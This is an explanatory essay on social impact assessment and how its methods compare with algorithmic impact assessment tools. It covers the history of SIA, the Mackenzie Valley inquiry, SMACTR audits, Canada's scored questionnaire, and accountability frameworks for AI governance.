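# Social impact assessment as a model for algorithmic impact assessment

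## Social impact assessment in development planning

Social impact assessment (SIA) is the practice of analysing, monitoring and managing how a planned intervention, such as a dam, a mine, a road or a new policy, affects people's lives. It developed in the 1970s alongside environmental impact assessment (EIA), the study of a project's likely environmental effects before a government grants permission. More recently, people working on AI governance have looked to these methods when designing algorithmic impact assessments, which document an algorithmic system, evaluate its likely effects and assign responsibility for them. SIA's value as a model depends partly on how it works, and how well, in development planning.

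### Origins

Before 1970, US agencies assessed the social effects of public works only piecemeal. According to the Interorganizational Committee on Guidelines and Principles for Social Impact Assessment (1994), a group of American social scientists who wrote guidance for federal agencies, officials focused mainly on economic costs and assumed that money could compensate for other harms. An agency could displace a whole neighbourhood without much concern if comparable housing existed elsewhere, ignoring the social networks that people relied on in hard times.

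The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Richard Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before any action that would significantly affect the "human environment", and to draw on the social sciences in doing so. The Trans-Alaska oil pipeline was an early test of the law. *When and Where is Social Impact Assessment Required?* (Burdge and Taylor, 2012) recounts that the Interior Department filed a six-page statement in February 1970. Two days later, three environmental groups sued because the statement ignored what hot oil would do to permafrost and how the line would disrupt caribou migration. When the permit came three years later, the statement had grown to six feet of paper. *Environmental Impact Analysis* (Brew) describes how the analysis by then covered the state's socioeconomic environment and a wide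 range of alternatives. The term "social impact assessment" first came into use during this work.

Social effects had a weak position in the new system. Under the NEPA regulations, economic or social effects alone did not require an agency to write an impact statement. The agency had to discuss them only if it was already preparing a statement and they were connected to physical effects. Canada's federal assessment law of 1992 had a similar limit. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995) attribute the narrow biophysical focus of much EIA partly to such laws. NEPA's duty was also procedural. The committee noted that an agency's greatest legal risk came from failing to analyse a bad effect in advance, and that causing one carried much less risk.

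The field still grew. In *Social impact assessment*, Esteves, Franks and Vanclay (2012) found one Google Scholar listing for the term from 1973, 97 from 1977 and 624 from 2010. Its purpose also widened, for reasons that had little to do with US law. Many large projects went ahead in countries without a statute like NEPA, or under overlapping rules from the World Bank, aid agencies and national governments, so an assessment had to be useful even where no regulator demanded it. Companies learned that conflict with local people delayed projects and raised their cost. Lenders began to attach social conditions to finance. From 2006, the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, required action plans with mitigation measures, cost estimates and monitoring. South Africa introduced social and labour plans for mines in 2004, and Queensland in Australia came to require a management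 plan that ran from the start of a resource project to its closure. A forecast written to win a permit could not meet these needs, but it was still the most common form of SIA when Esteves and colleagues wrote.

### Two statements of principle

The best-known account of the wider practice is *International Principles For Social Impact Assessment* (Vanclay, 2003), which comes from the International Association for Impact Assessment, the field's professional body. The American sociologist Rabel Burdge started the project, and Frank Vanclay, then at the University of Tasmania, chaired the team and wrote the text. Over five years, the team held workshops on six continents and consulted several hundred people, about fifty of whom made substantial contributions. The text is a discussion document that countries and industries can use to develop their own rules.

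Its definition of SIA includes "analysing, monitoring and managing", so the work goes beyond prediction and continues after the decision. SIA covers "intended and unintended social consequences, both positive and negative", such as the jobs a company promises and a rise in rents that nobody planned. Vanclay even argues that securing benefits can matter more than limiting harm. The consequences are those of "planned interventions", which include policies, programmes and plans as well as building projects, and of "any social change processes invoked by those interventions". These processes include knock-on effects, as when a new motorway draws housing to the edge of a city and shops in the centre close. The definition also gives SIA a purpose, a more sustainable and equitable environment, which commits the assessor to a goal beyond accurate measurement.

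Vanclay describes social impacts as changes to one or more of eight things, a list that SMACTR, a 2020 framework for auditing AI systems inside companies, later borrowed:

- people's way of life: how they live, work, play and deal with one another from day to day
- their culture, including shared beliefs, customs and language
- their community: its cohesion, stability, character and services
- their political systems, above all how far they can take part in decisions that affect them
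- their environment, from air, water and food to noise, physical safety and control over resources
- their health and wellbeing, in a broad sense that includes mental, social and spiritual wellbeing
- their personal and property rights, including economic loss and violations of civil liberties
- their fears and aspirations, for themselves, their community and their children

The document also separates three levels of statement: core values, which are beliefs that practitioners hold as premises; principles, which are general statements of what ought to happen; and guidelines, which are instructions for a specific course of action. One core value is that people have a right to be involved in decisions about interventions that will affect their lives. A related principle is that a development should be broadly acceptable to the communities it will benefit or affect. Vanclay leaves the guidelines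 to be worked out with the people who will have to follow them because, he argues, practitioners, regulators and companies ignore rules they had no part in making. The document therefore describes what a good assessment respects, but leaves out practical details such as how many meetings to hold or who breaks a deadlock.

The American committee's 2003 revision, *Principles and guidelines for social impact assessment in the USA*, defines SIA as an effort to "assess, appraise or estimate, in advance" the likely social consequences of a proposed action. The committee wrote for agencies working under NEPA and wanted trained social scientists, replicable methods, and peer review before release.

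In *Principles for social impact assessment*, Vanclay (2006) compared the two documents and called the US one positivist and technocratic, meaning roughly that it treats social effects as facts for experts to measure. He called the international one democratic, participatory and constructivist. Constructivists hold that what counts as an impact depends partly on the meaning people give to a change. Vanclay was comparing his own document with a rival, though he found deficiencies in both, and Burdge had worked on both. The US text is also less one-sided than Vanclay's labels suggest. The committee told assessors to give high priority to impacts the public identifies and to seek out groups with little political power, and warned against dismissing local fears as mere perception.

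The documents differ on the public's role in the decision. In the US version, the public supplies knowledge and concerns to an agency, which then decides. The international version treats taking part in the decision as a right. A proponent, the organisation that wants to carry out the intervention, can meet the US standard by hiring good experts and consulting widely, but has to give up some control to meet the international one.

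### An assessment step by step

The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry in Canada (1974–77) shows most of the steps in practice. Two proponents, Canadian Arctic Gas and Foothills Pipe Lines, wanted to carry Arctic natural gas south along the Mackenzie River. The federal government favoured a pipeline, and the National Energy Board, which would hear the applications, regarded land claims and social effects as outside its jurisdiction. *The Origins and Legacy of the Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry* (Loo, 2025) argues from archival records that Ottawa created a separate inquiry in response to Indigenous and environmental opposition, and that officials in the department for northern affairs also wanted to keep the energy board out of their area of authority. The government appointed a judge, Thomas Berger, to lead it. The inquiry was a public commission that predates the International Principles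 by a quarter of a century, but *The Berger Inquiry* (Gamble, 1978) already treated it as an impact assessment process. In *The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry*, Berger (1978) suggested that it might be unique in Canadian experience because it set out to determine the impact of a large frontier project in advance.

An assessor begins by identifying the people who stand to gain or lose. Those with the least power seldom come forward early, so the assessor has to seek them out. *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland* (Berger, 1977) reports that the Mackenzie Valley pipeline inquiry heard 300 experts at formal hearings in Yellowknife, then travelled to 35 communities, where almost a thousand northerners gave evidence. Businessmen in Yellowknife favoured the pipeline, while virtually everyone in one distant village opposed it.

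Assessors then record a baseline of conditions before the intervention so that they can measure change. It typically covers population, employment, local institutions and existing trends. A baseline can mislead when it omits things that nobody has counted. Government policy had been based on the assumption that the Indigenous economy was dying, but Berger found that income in kind from hunting, fishing and trapping mattered far more than officials had thought. If the baseline had included only wages, the pipeline's jobs would have looked like pure gain.

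Scoping determines which activities and effects the assessor will study. The energy board's narrow scope had helped cause the dispute, whereas Berger set a wide one. Federal guidelines from 1972 assumed that an oil pipeline would follow a gas pipeline, and they called for attention to cumulative impact, the combined effect of many interventions that may each look minor alone. Berger therefore assessed a whole energy corridor, which might later include roads, and the oil and gas exploration it would encourage. The Arctic Gas project alone involved 6,000 pipeline workers in the North, about 130 gravel-mining operations and 600 river and stream crossings.

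Prediction follows. The committee defines a forecast impact as the difference between two futures:

impact = conditions expected with the project − conditions expected without it

The baseline cannot substitute for a forecast of the future without the project, because a town may grow or shrink even if nothing is built. To estimate the project's effect, the committee recommends studying a place where a similar project has already gone ahead and applying the changes observed there to the new site, with a third place that has no project as a control. Berger relied on the region's own recent past. Alcoholism, crime, violence and welfare dependence had risen over the previous decade as industry expanded, and he concluded that the social consequences of a pipeline would be "devastating". He expected it to create few lasting jobs, since the finished line would need only about 250 people to run it,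 most of them from the South. Nobody could check these forecasts, because the pipeline was never built.

The assessor then compares alternatives, including not building. Berger rejected both routes proposed across the northern Yukon, one of which ran through the calving grounds of a caribou herd. He saw fewer environmental problems with a route along the Alaska Highway but declined to endorse it because nobody had yet assessed its social and economic effects. His letter to the minister included a separate section on not building. He judged that hunting, fishing and trapping would hardly change and that mining and government jobs would continue, but that the town of Inuvik and other settlements in the Mackenzie Delta would suffer a setback.

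Mitigation means avoiding an effect where possible, reducing it where not, and compensating for what remains. Berger proposed sanctuaries for whales and birds, and his second volume (1977) set out terms and conditions for any future pipeline. He saw no such remedy for the social damage and believed that more money, social workers, doctors and police would not begin to solve the problem. He recommended delaying any pipeline in the Mackenzie Valley for ten years so that the government and Indigenous peoples could settle land claims first.

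Monitoring, the last step, means comparing forecasts with events and adjusting the project or its mitigation. The Mackenzie case offers no example, but the committee gives one that shows why monitoring has to continue to the end of a project's life. Morgan City in Louisiana called itself the shrimp capital of the world in the 1950s, then moved into offshore oil. When oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, the town could not return to shrimping because the processing plants had closed and most of the boats had decayed or lost their crews. The committee wants proponents and communities to share the task of monitoring, but concedes that few federal agencies have the resources to do it for long.

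It is hard to attribute the refusal of the Mackenzie pipeline to its social impacts alone, although Burdge and Taylor call it the first case in which a government refused a project for that reason. The government did accept the ten-year delay, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. But as Loo points out, the energy board separately recommended against the Mackenzie route in 1977, largely for technical reasons, and did not consider unsettled land claims a sufficient reason to wait.

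The inquiry also did not set a standard for the next project. In 1981 the board and the government approved a pipeline from Norman Wells through Sahtu Dene territory, within the ten-year delay Berger had recommended and without comparable hearings. The delay on the larger project did matter, because the Inuvialuit, Gwich'in and Sahtu settled their land claims between 1984 and 1993. When the Mackenzie pipeline was proposed again in the 2000s, they were partners in a group with a 33 per cent share. The board approved it in 2010, but Imperial Oil pulled out in 2017 because gas had become cheap. Loo remarks that no assessment process can readily control where capital goes.

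### How well it works

Much of the evidence on how well SIA works is the judgement of its practitioners. Esteves and colleagues, themselves practitioners, list its failings frankly but do not count how often an assessment has led to a project being stopped or redesigned. In their view, the public expects an assessment to settle whether a project is acceptable but gets at best a series of small improvements, and at worst a feeble attempt to make the project look legitimate.

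Part of the trouble is that the proponent's own project managers often commission the work, and many have little social training. Jon Samuel, then head of social performance at the mining company Anglo American, told Esteves and colleagues that such people "stick with what they know" because social analysis is messy and its implications for the project are uncertain. Regulators have limited capacity to check quality, so proponents tend to submit reports that only just pass. Some of these reports are little more than community profiles compiled from existing statistics. Assessors also rarely refer to other assessments in the same area, so cumulative impact goes largely unexamined.

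Timing is another weakness. The committee observes that social impacts begin on the day a proposal becomes known, as speculators buy land and politicians take positions, and it urges assessors to report their first findings before an agency has committed itself. This standard is hard to meet. In the three years before Berger's appointment, at least five federal ministers, including the prime minister, had given speeches in favour of a northern gas pipeline. Esteves and colleagues likewise find that social specialists have too little influence over which alternatives a proponent considers.

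Forecasts have also been poor where anyone has checked them. The committee cites research that found an average error of 50 to 100 per cent in demographic and economic projections. It therefore advises assessors to make more modest claims. They should identify the important effects roughly before measuring the obvious ones precisely, and where the evidence is unclear, they should conclude that an impact cannot be ruled out. This advice is sensible, but it makes an assessment easier for a determined project proponent to dispute.

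Practitioners point to successes. Burdge and Taylor say anticipatory planning worked for the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and they know of no unforeseen environmental damage there before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. Their example concerns the physical environment, however. They are more pessimistic about SIA in US agencies, where many administrators believe public meetings satisfy the requirement.

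Esteves and colleagues see promise in management plans that continue after the permit is granted, tighter instructions from regulators, and joint consultation by neighbouring developers, which spares communities from answering the same questions repeatedly. They also see promise in "free, prior and informed consent", a standard that grew out of the rights of Indigenous peoples and would give an assessment a purpose separate from EIA. Views differ on how much power it would transfer. The International Finance Corporation took consent to mean agreement on the outcome of negotiations, without a veto, while many others hold that it includes the right to refuse.

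## How two AI instruments identify and grade social impacts

SMACTR and Canada's tool are both used to assess, before an AI system goes into use, what it might do to people and how serious that would be, and both turn the findings into a grade. SMACTR is an audit that a company carries out on its own products, and it includes a document titled "social impact assessment". Canada's tool is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete before they automate decisions about people.

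### SMACTR's internal audit

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed SMACTR as a way for companies to find harmful effects before launch. Most of them worked at Google. Outside auditors, they argue, can usually query a finished system but cannot see its training data or intermediate models, and they tend to arrive after the system has already affected people. A company's own auditors have that access and can still recommend abandoning the product. They judge it against the company's declared AI principles, such as privacy or non-discrimination. The audit has five stages:

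- Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for, then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
- Mapping: they record who is building the system, interview engineers, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail.
- Artifact collection: they gather documents about the model and its data, including its intended uses and its performance for different groups.
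- Testing: they try to make the system fail and enter the risks in a chart.
- Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles, agree a mitigation plan with the engineers and write a final report.

The paper follows an invented consultancy, Company X, through audits for two invented clients. One wants a child-abuse screening tool, similar to real ones that researchers have studied. The other wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles.

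Raji and colleagues give the social impact assessment only two paragraphs. They take the definition from Vanclay's 2003 principles, along with the list of eight things that may change in people's lives. They keep seven items nearly intact but change the eighth, "fears and aspirations", to "experiences (positive or negative)". This change loses the fears that people can have, and act on, before anyone switches a system on. A parent who hears that an agency plans to score families might stop asking it for help.

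The definition is also narrower than Vanclay's because it mentions only unintended consequences, while his also covers intended ones. A child-abuse screening tool is meant to send investigators to some families and not others, so if it worked as planned, its main social effect would fall outside the definition.

The framework uses the phrase "analyze and mitigate" where Vanclay has "analysing, monitoring and managing". Other parts of the audit partly make up for the missing monitoring with a recommendation that companies keep testing products after launch. However, these tests look for software failures, and the framework assigns nobody to check whether the predicted social effects occurred. It also doesn't require a baseline description of people's lives or a forecast of what would happen without the system.

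### From severity to a risk chart

In the social impact assessment, auditors identify the social, economic and cultural harms the system may cause in its setting, then judge their severity, which depends on how the system is used. Raji and colleagues point out that the same algorithm could carry very different risks when used to identify tumours rather than cats.

The assessment informs the ethical review, and auditors use its severity judgement again in the testing stage. There they estimate the likelihood of each failure from how often it occurs when they try to provoke it. They combine severity and likelihood in a risk chart and mark each risk high, mid or low. The likelihood estimate is less reliable than the severity judgement. Auditors choose test inputs to make the system fail, so the failure rate in testing may be far from the rate in ordinary use. Testing the software also cannot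 show how often a caseworker will defer to a wrong score.

The child-abuse tool's potential harms are clearly severe from the start. A false alarm can lead to separating a family that could have recovered, and a missed case can leave a child injured or dead. The auditors would test whether the tool had learned to associate abuse with race or socioeconomic status and flag its use of sensitive data about minors. Company X might stall or cancel the project as a result of the audit.

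The photo booth seems nearly harmless at the scoping stage, where the worst expected outcome is that some customers feel excluded or dissatisfied. Mapping shows that these customers might include people with autism or people from cultures with different norms about smiling. Testing then finds that the smile detector performs worse for some under-represented groups. Company X could retrain the model on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off unless the customer opts in, and approve the product. In this example, the failure analysis and the tests do more than the social impact assessment to identify the people at risk.

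Affected people have a small part in the process. Raji and colleagues want the ethical review to include independent experts and marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. But the stakeholder map, which in SIA would show who stands to gain or lose, covers the product and engineering teams and the people who help with the audit. It leaves out families that the screening tool might flag. The interviews are also with people close to the development work.

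Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and that an audit can become a way to manage its reputation. They note that internal audits are only one of several required checks in aviation and pharmaceuticals. They leave open how a company should choose which systems to audit, and how large a gap in performance between groups it should tolerate. Because both clients are fictional, the paper offers no evidence that an audit would stop a profitable product. It includes a full set of sample documents only for the photo booth, which is the easier case.

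### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's tool falls under the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for the federal government. Departments have had to comply with the directive since April 2020. It requires a senior official to publish an algorithmic impact assessment before a system begins to make or support administrative decisions, which are decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The proponent, meaning the department that wants to automate, fills in the questionnaire itself.

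About 97 institutions fall under the directive, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive applies to tools that estimate the probability of fraud or summarise an applicant's file for an officer, whether the tools use generative AI or simple rules, and even if the officer makes the final decision. It excludes spam filters and research prototypes. Unlike SIA, which covers policies, it also excludes systems that support policy decisions, although the Secretariat suggests that departments comply voluntarily for these.

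The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the tool's questions. The department uses a scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" to rate the possible effects of a decision in five areas: rights and freedoms; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health and wellbeing; economic interests; and the environment. It also states how long the effects could last, whether they are reversible, and which clients would suffer most.

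Several of Vanclay's eight categories reappear in these ratings, but culture, community and political systems do not. All the ratings except the environmental one concern individuals. If an immigration tool led officers to refuse many applicants from one community, the department could describe that group as badly affected, but it could not rate the effect on the community as a whole. No question covers cumulative impact, such as the effect on a person assessed by several departments' systems.

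The questionnaire has rough equivalents of other steps in SIA. The department reports its current performance as a kind of baseline, states whether it considered a process without automation, and describes what would happen if it did not deploy the system. Most of these questions are about the service, though, with little about the people who use it. The listed consequences of not deploying are a missing or slow service, excessive cost, lower quality and missed targets. A department that thought some clients would be better off without the system would have to write that in under "other".

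### How the score works

The current scoring rules appear in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guidance page last updated in May 2026. The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Their total is the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, produce a mitigation score. The tool then calculates a current score:

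mitigation score below 80% of the maximum: current score = raw impact score

mitigation score at 80% or above: current score = raw impact score × 0.85

The current score, as a percentage of the 169 available points, determines the impact level, and each level has its own requirements. The requirements below come from the 2023 text of the directive, parts of which the Secretariat has since revised.

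| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

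Suppose a department wants to automate benefit decisions, and its answers give a raw score of 90 out of 169, or 53 per cent. This puts the system at level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it passes the 80 per cent threshold of 61.6. The tool then deducts 13.5 points, which lowers the current score to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and moves the system to level II. With one mitigation point fewer, the system would have stayed at level III, where a person has to make the final decision.

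The weights also limit how much the expected effects on people can count. A system with the maximum score on every impact question and zero on all the others would reach only 31 per cent, which is level II. Such a system is unlikely, because one that can do serious damage will usually score points for its data and design too. Still, questions about data carry slightly more weight than questions about impact, and a very high rating for effects on rights does not determine the level by itself. SMACTR grades each risk separately, so a serious one stays visible even if the others are mild. But Canada's tool has a published formula that anyone can check, while SMACTR leaves the weighing to the auditors.

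The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but not for risk questions, where ignorance lowers the raw score. A few risk questions, such as the one about bias in training data, do let the department answer "unsure" and explain why. The American guidance on SIA tends instead to keep uncertain impacts under consideration.

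### What departments have published

Compliance was slow at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a Globe and Mail finding that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The Treasury Board replied that more would follow.

Records on the Open Government Portal include the immigration department's tools for processing privately sponsored refugee applications (2022) and a Treasury Board Secretariat staffing pilot that used Knockri (2024). Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a tool that summarises claims. Some of the results impose few requirements. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a machine-learning system in employment insurance, required no staff training or special approval, which corresponds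 to level I. That document also reproduces the department's answers, so outsiders can at least see what the department believed and dispute it.

An outsider cannot easily tell whether the answers are right. Research Money reported the scholar Fenwick McKelvey's criticisms that a questionnaire may be a weak instrument of evaluation and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. The wording of the questions supports these criticisms. "Moderate" and "high" have no numerical definition, and the department that picks between them has an interest in the lower one, which brings fewer obligations. Many mitigation questions also ask only whether a procedure exists, so a department can truthfully report that it has a documented process for testing data for bias even if the tests found bias.

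The assessments cover only part of the government's use of AI. In November 2025 Canada released a separate federal register of AI systems, which listed 409 systems at 42 institutions, 86 per cent of them for internal use. The directive can still apply to internal systems, since a tool for officers can affect decisions about the public. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full register. Das and colleagues found that the entries described technical functions but gave little information about the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems require of staff. They concluded that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability". They did not examine the algorithmic impact assessments, which include questions on some of these matters, including overrides and recourse.

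### Hiring, consultation and peer review

In February 2021 the Globe and Mail reported that the Department of National Defence had used AI tools in hiring without completing an assessment. This was a sensitive use. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 proposal for the tool, quotes an Ipsos poll in which only 22 per cent of Canadians found algorithms acceptable in human resources decisions. The directive covered hiring weakly because it did not yet apply to services inside government.

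The Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) closed that gap by adding internal services such as hiring, performance management and security screening. The scope guide now lists National Defence as subject to the directive, although the Canadian Armed Forces are not, and includes AI résumé screening among the covered systems. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had also recommended replacing the word "Canadians" with "clients". According to the scope guide, the protection extends to non-Canadians, which matters for people applying to enter the country.

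The questionnaire has grown as well. The team that runs it calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group. An earlier version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and it mainly described consultation with privacy and legal advisers, digital policy teams and outside experts. Since 2025, the questionnaire has asked whether the department will consult the clients most affected by the system and any clients or communities it will harm. If not, the department must explain why.

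This brings the tool closer to SIA, but the score gives departments little reason to consult. Consultation accounts for at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67, or 87 per cent, and qualify for the full deduction. The department also still makes the decision, whatever the consultation finds, which the American version of SIA allows but Vanclay's does not.

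Peer review is the main check on a department's answers. The 2023 amendments required departments to publish the findings, in full or in summary, before launch. Under the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers should now begin by comparing the answers with the evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers need relevant expertise, normally five years of experience, and must declare conflicts of interest. However, the department selects and may pay them, and they do not have to reproduce the system's results. Level I systems need no review, so a department that understates its system's impact may avoid the review that would reveal the error.

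The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the most recent amendment, would also strengthen oversight after launch by requiring departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. This is closer to the monitoring stage of SIA than anything in SMACTR is. The draft would also require a senior official to approve systems at the two lowest levels.

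None of this shows that Canada's tool descends from SIA. The directive, the questionnaire and the Secretariat's guides do not mention SIA. The Secretariat attributes the tool to "best practices" and consultation, and says it organised the questions around government policy, ethics and administrative law. The 2018 proposal defines an impact assessment only generally, as a way to analyse the possible consequences of an initiative. Administrative law is the more visible influence. It explains why the questionnaire centres on a decision about one client, and why so many of the safeguards concern reasons, records and the chance to challenge the result.

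## Who must answer for an assessment's findings

A company that uses SMACTR judges its own findings, and so, for most systems, does a department that completes Canada's tool. Moss, Watkins and colleagues, in *Assembling Accountability* (2021), argue that an assessment made this way holds nobody to account, however careful it is. Their report for Data & Society, a research institute in New York, compares five established kinds of assessment:

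- fiscal: what a new development will cost a city and bring in
- environmental: EIA, mainly as practised under NEPA
- human rights: how a company's operations affect people's rights, usually studied by a consultancy that the company hires
- data protection: required by EU law where the use of personal data puts people at high risk
- privacy: how US federal agencies, and some companies, handle information that identifies people

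SIA appears only in a footnote, alongside health, biodiversity and racial equity assessments, so what the report offers on SIA comes mostly through its discussion of EIA, a related method. The authors chose the five assessments they examine because these share themes with algorithmic harms and are already used by institutions likely to deal with AI. They also remark that most social impact analyses take place after the event, which does not fit SIA as Vanclay or the American committee describes it.

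### Actor, forum and impact

Moss and colleagues take their definition of accountability from a 2007 article by Mark Bovens. Under this definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, an energy company that wants to drill on federal land is an actor, and the agency that can refuse the permit is its forum. A company's voluntary audit may do good, but it doesn't meet this definition because the company is both the actor and the forum.

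The definition also affects what an assessment measures. A harm is what a person suffers, and an impact is a measurable proxy for it. If a hiring algorithm makes more mistakes about women than about men, the impact is the gap in error rates, and the harm is that a woman is unfairly denied a job.

On this view, impacts and accountability develop together. People can't hold a company responsible for an effect until they agree on how to measure it and trace it to the company, but they have little reason to agree on a measure until somebody has to answer for the result. Lawsuits, later statutes and research gradually widened the list of impacts considered under NEPA to include traffic, damage to archaeological sites and the unequal burden of pollution on different communities.

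The choice of measure can also hide the harm people experience. In 2016 the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide whether to permit a large development. The council's consultants converted the effects on schools, policing and jobs into costs and revenues for the city budget. This made the effects comparable, but residents would experience a shortfall as crowded classrooms or slower fire engines. In a companion paper, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues warn that algorithmic impacts could likewise become figures that organisations understand but that reflect too little of what people suffer.

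The "four-fifths rule" in US discrimination practice shows why such figures are attractive. Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022) explain in *Obligations to assess* that the rule treats a selection process as suspect if a disadvantaged group's success rate is less than 80 per cent of the advantaged group's. A screening tool that accepts 50 of 100 men passes if it accepts 40 of 100 women and fails if it accepts 39. The rule is common in fairness software because engineers can calculate it and adjust a model to satisfy it, though it lacks a clear empirical basis. A pass also doesn't show whether the tool's criteria made sense for any of the 200 applicants.

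Measures of error miss some harms. Moss and colleagues use the term "specification dilemma" for the problem that a system can do harm both when it fails and when it works exactly as specified. A wrong match by a facial recognition system can lead to a wrongful arrest. A system that never made a mistake could still deter people from joining a protest, and police often use facial recognition on minorities who have long been under surveillance. Greater accuracy would reduce wrongful arrests but might make the surveillance worse. SMACTR's social impact assessment has a similar gap, since it covers only unintended consequences.

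Several audits of one system may not settle the matter either. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores reports of child abuse for risk. One team audited it for racial differences in accuracy. Two ethicists compared it with the alternatives, including using no tool, and assumed that families would experience an investigation mainly as support. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks spoke to families and found that some avoided asking for help because another contact with the agency might raise their score. SIA practitioners look for this kind of fear, which the accuracy audit could not have detected. Moss and colleagues conclude that only a forum with recognised authority can decide how much each kind of evidence should count.

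### The ten components

Moss and colleagues drew on the laws, histories and sample reports of the five practices to derive ten components that every assessment process has in some form. The table applies them to SMACTR, to Canada's tool, and to an example from their report, Anadarko Petroleum's 2014 proposal to build dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of Wyoming.

| Component | Wyoming gas wells | SMACTR | Canada's tool |
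|---|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy: what gives it authority | NEPA and other environmental laws | The company's own AI principles | A Treasury Board directive |
| Actor and forum: who answers to whom | Anadarko to the Bureau of Land Management | The company to itself | The department to the Treasury Board at level IV, otherwise to voters and courts |
| Catalysing event: what triggers it | A plan to drill on federal land | The company's choice | A plan to automate all or part of an administrative decision |
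| Time frame | Before the permit | Before launch, with later testing advised | Before the system goes into use |
| Public access | Assessment published | No duty to publish | Results published |
| Public consultation | Open comment period | Marginalised groups should join the ethical review | Department states whether it will consult |
| Method | Field surveys, compared with a smaller project and with none | Documents, interviews, failure analysis and tests | Scored questionnaire |
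| Assessors | Consultants hired by Anadarko | The company's auditors | The department, with peer review from level II |
| Impacts: what it measures | Severity of changes to air, soil, water, species and cultural sites | Severity and likelihood of each failure | One score, converted to four levels |
| Harms and redress | Mitigation, and lawsuits if the assessment is inadequate | Redesign or cancellation, with no remedy for people harmed | Safeguards by level, and recourse for individual clients |

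The Wyoming case is the only one in which an outside body can refuse any project based on the project's assessment. This satisfies the definition of accountability but does not guarantee protection. Anadarko paid the consultants, and the bureau had to weigh the environment against energy production goals and granted the permit.

Courts can be a further check. In 2020 a US court found the environmental assessment of the Dakota Access oil pipeline inadequate. But Moss and colleagues acknowledge that US courts have not reliably protected Black, Brown and Indigenous communities under NEPA. Some assessments failed to consider the people living closest to a dangerous facility, or alternative sites for it.

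The authors recommend no single arrangement of the components, because systems, governing bodies and affected communities differ too much. They want the people involved, including those at risk, to agree on an arrangement for each field. This approach fits their view that impacts emerge from relationships of accountability, but it gives legislators a set of questions to work through and no draft law.

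### How accountability fails

Data & Society lists ways in which each component can fail. One is that the actor and the forum can be the same body. This affects human rights assessments as well as SMACTR, since a company usually commissions the study and then decides which findings to act on. An ombudsman inside the company can create some distance between the two roles, but Data & Society says the company must still answer to someone outside.

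An outside forum may have no power. Journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and Gender Shades tested commercial facial recognition for race and gender bias. Both created public pressure, but neither could order a change, and public attention fades. In 2021, Moss and colleagues judged that Canada's tool could not serve as a forum either. The later duty to publish peer reviews gives critics more information, but an outside body still doesn't have to approve assessments below level IV.

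Consultation can also become a formality. Privacy and data protection assessments call for it, but its only stated purpose is to tell people about the project. The people most at risk may not know about the process or may not have time to take part. Moss and colleagues therefore suggest paying some participants for their work. Payment would make consultation fairer, but it would not give participants a say in the decision.

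The human rights assessment of Facebook in Myanmar shows how far the impacts reported in an assessment can be from the harm itself. More than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, and critics blamed Facebook for its part in the violence. In 2018 the company hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effects. The consultants visited Myanmar and interviewed about 60 potentially affected people and other stakeholders, as well as Facebook employees. They reported effects on security, privacy, freedom of expression, children's rights, non-discrimination, access to culture and standard of living. They recommended that Facebook adopt a separate human rights policy and conduct similar assessments in other high-risk markets. Facebook published the report, although no law required it to.

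According to Data & Society, the report never used the word "refugee" or a synonym, and did not directly acknowledge the genocide. It referred to people as "rights holders". It listed Facebook's possible failure to find and remove accounts that incited violence as one of the risks to security. A company can measure and improve its removal of accounts, but this is very different from addressing a family's loss of its home. The missing word is weak evidence by itself, because generic terms like this are standard in human rights work and the report could have covered displacement under another heading. The lack of any forum mattered more. The assessment came after the violence, nobody outside Facebook could demand a fuller account, and any redress was voluntary.

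### The case for internal audits

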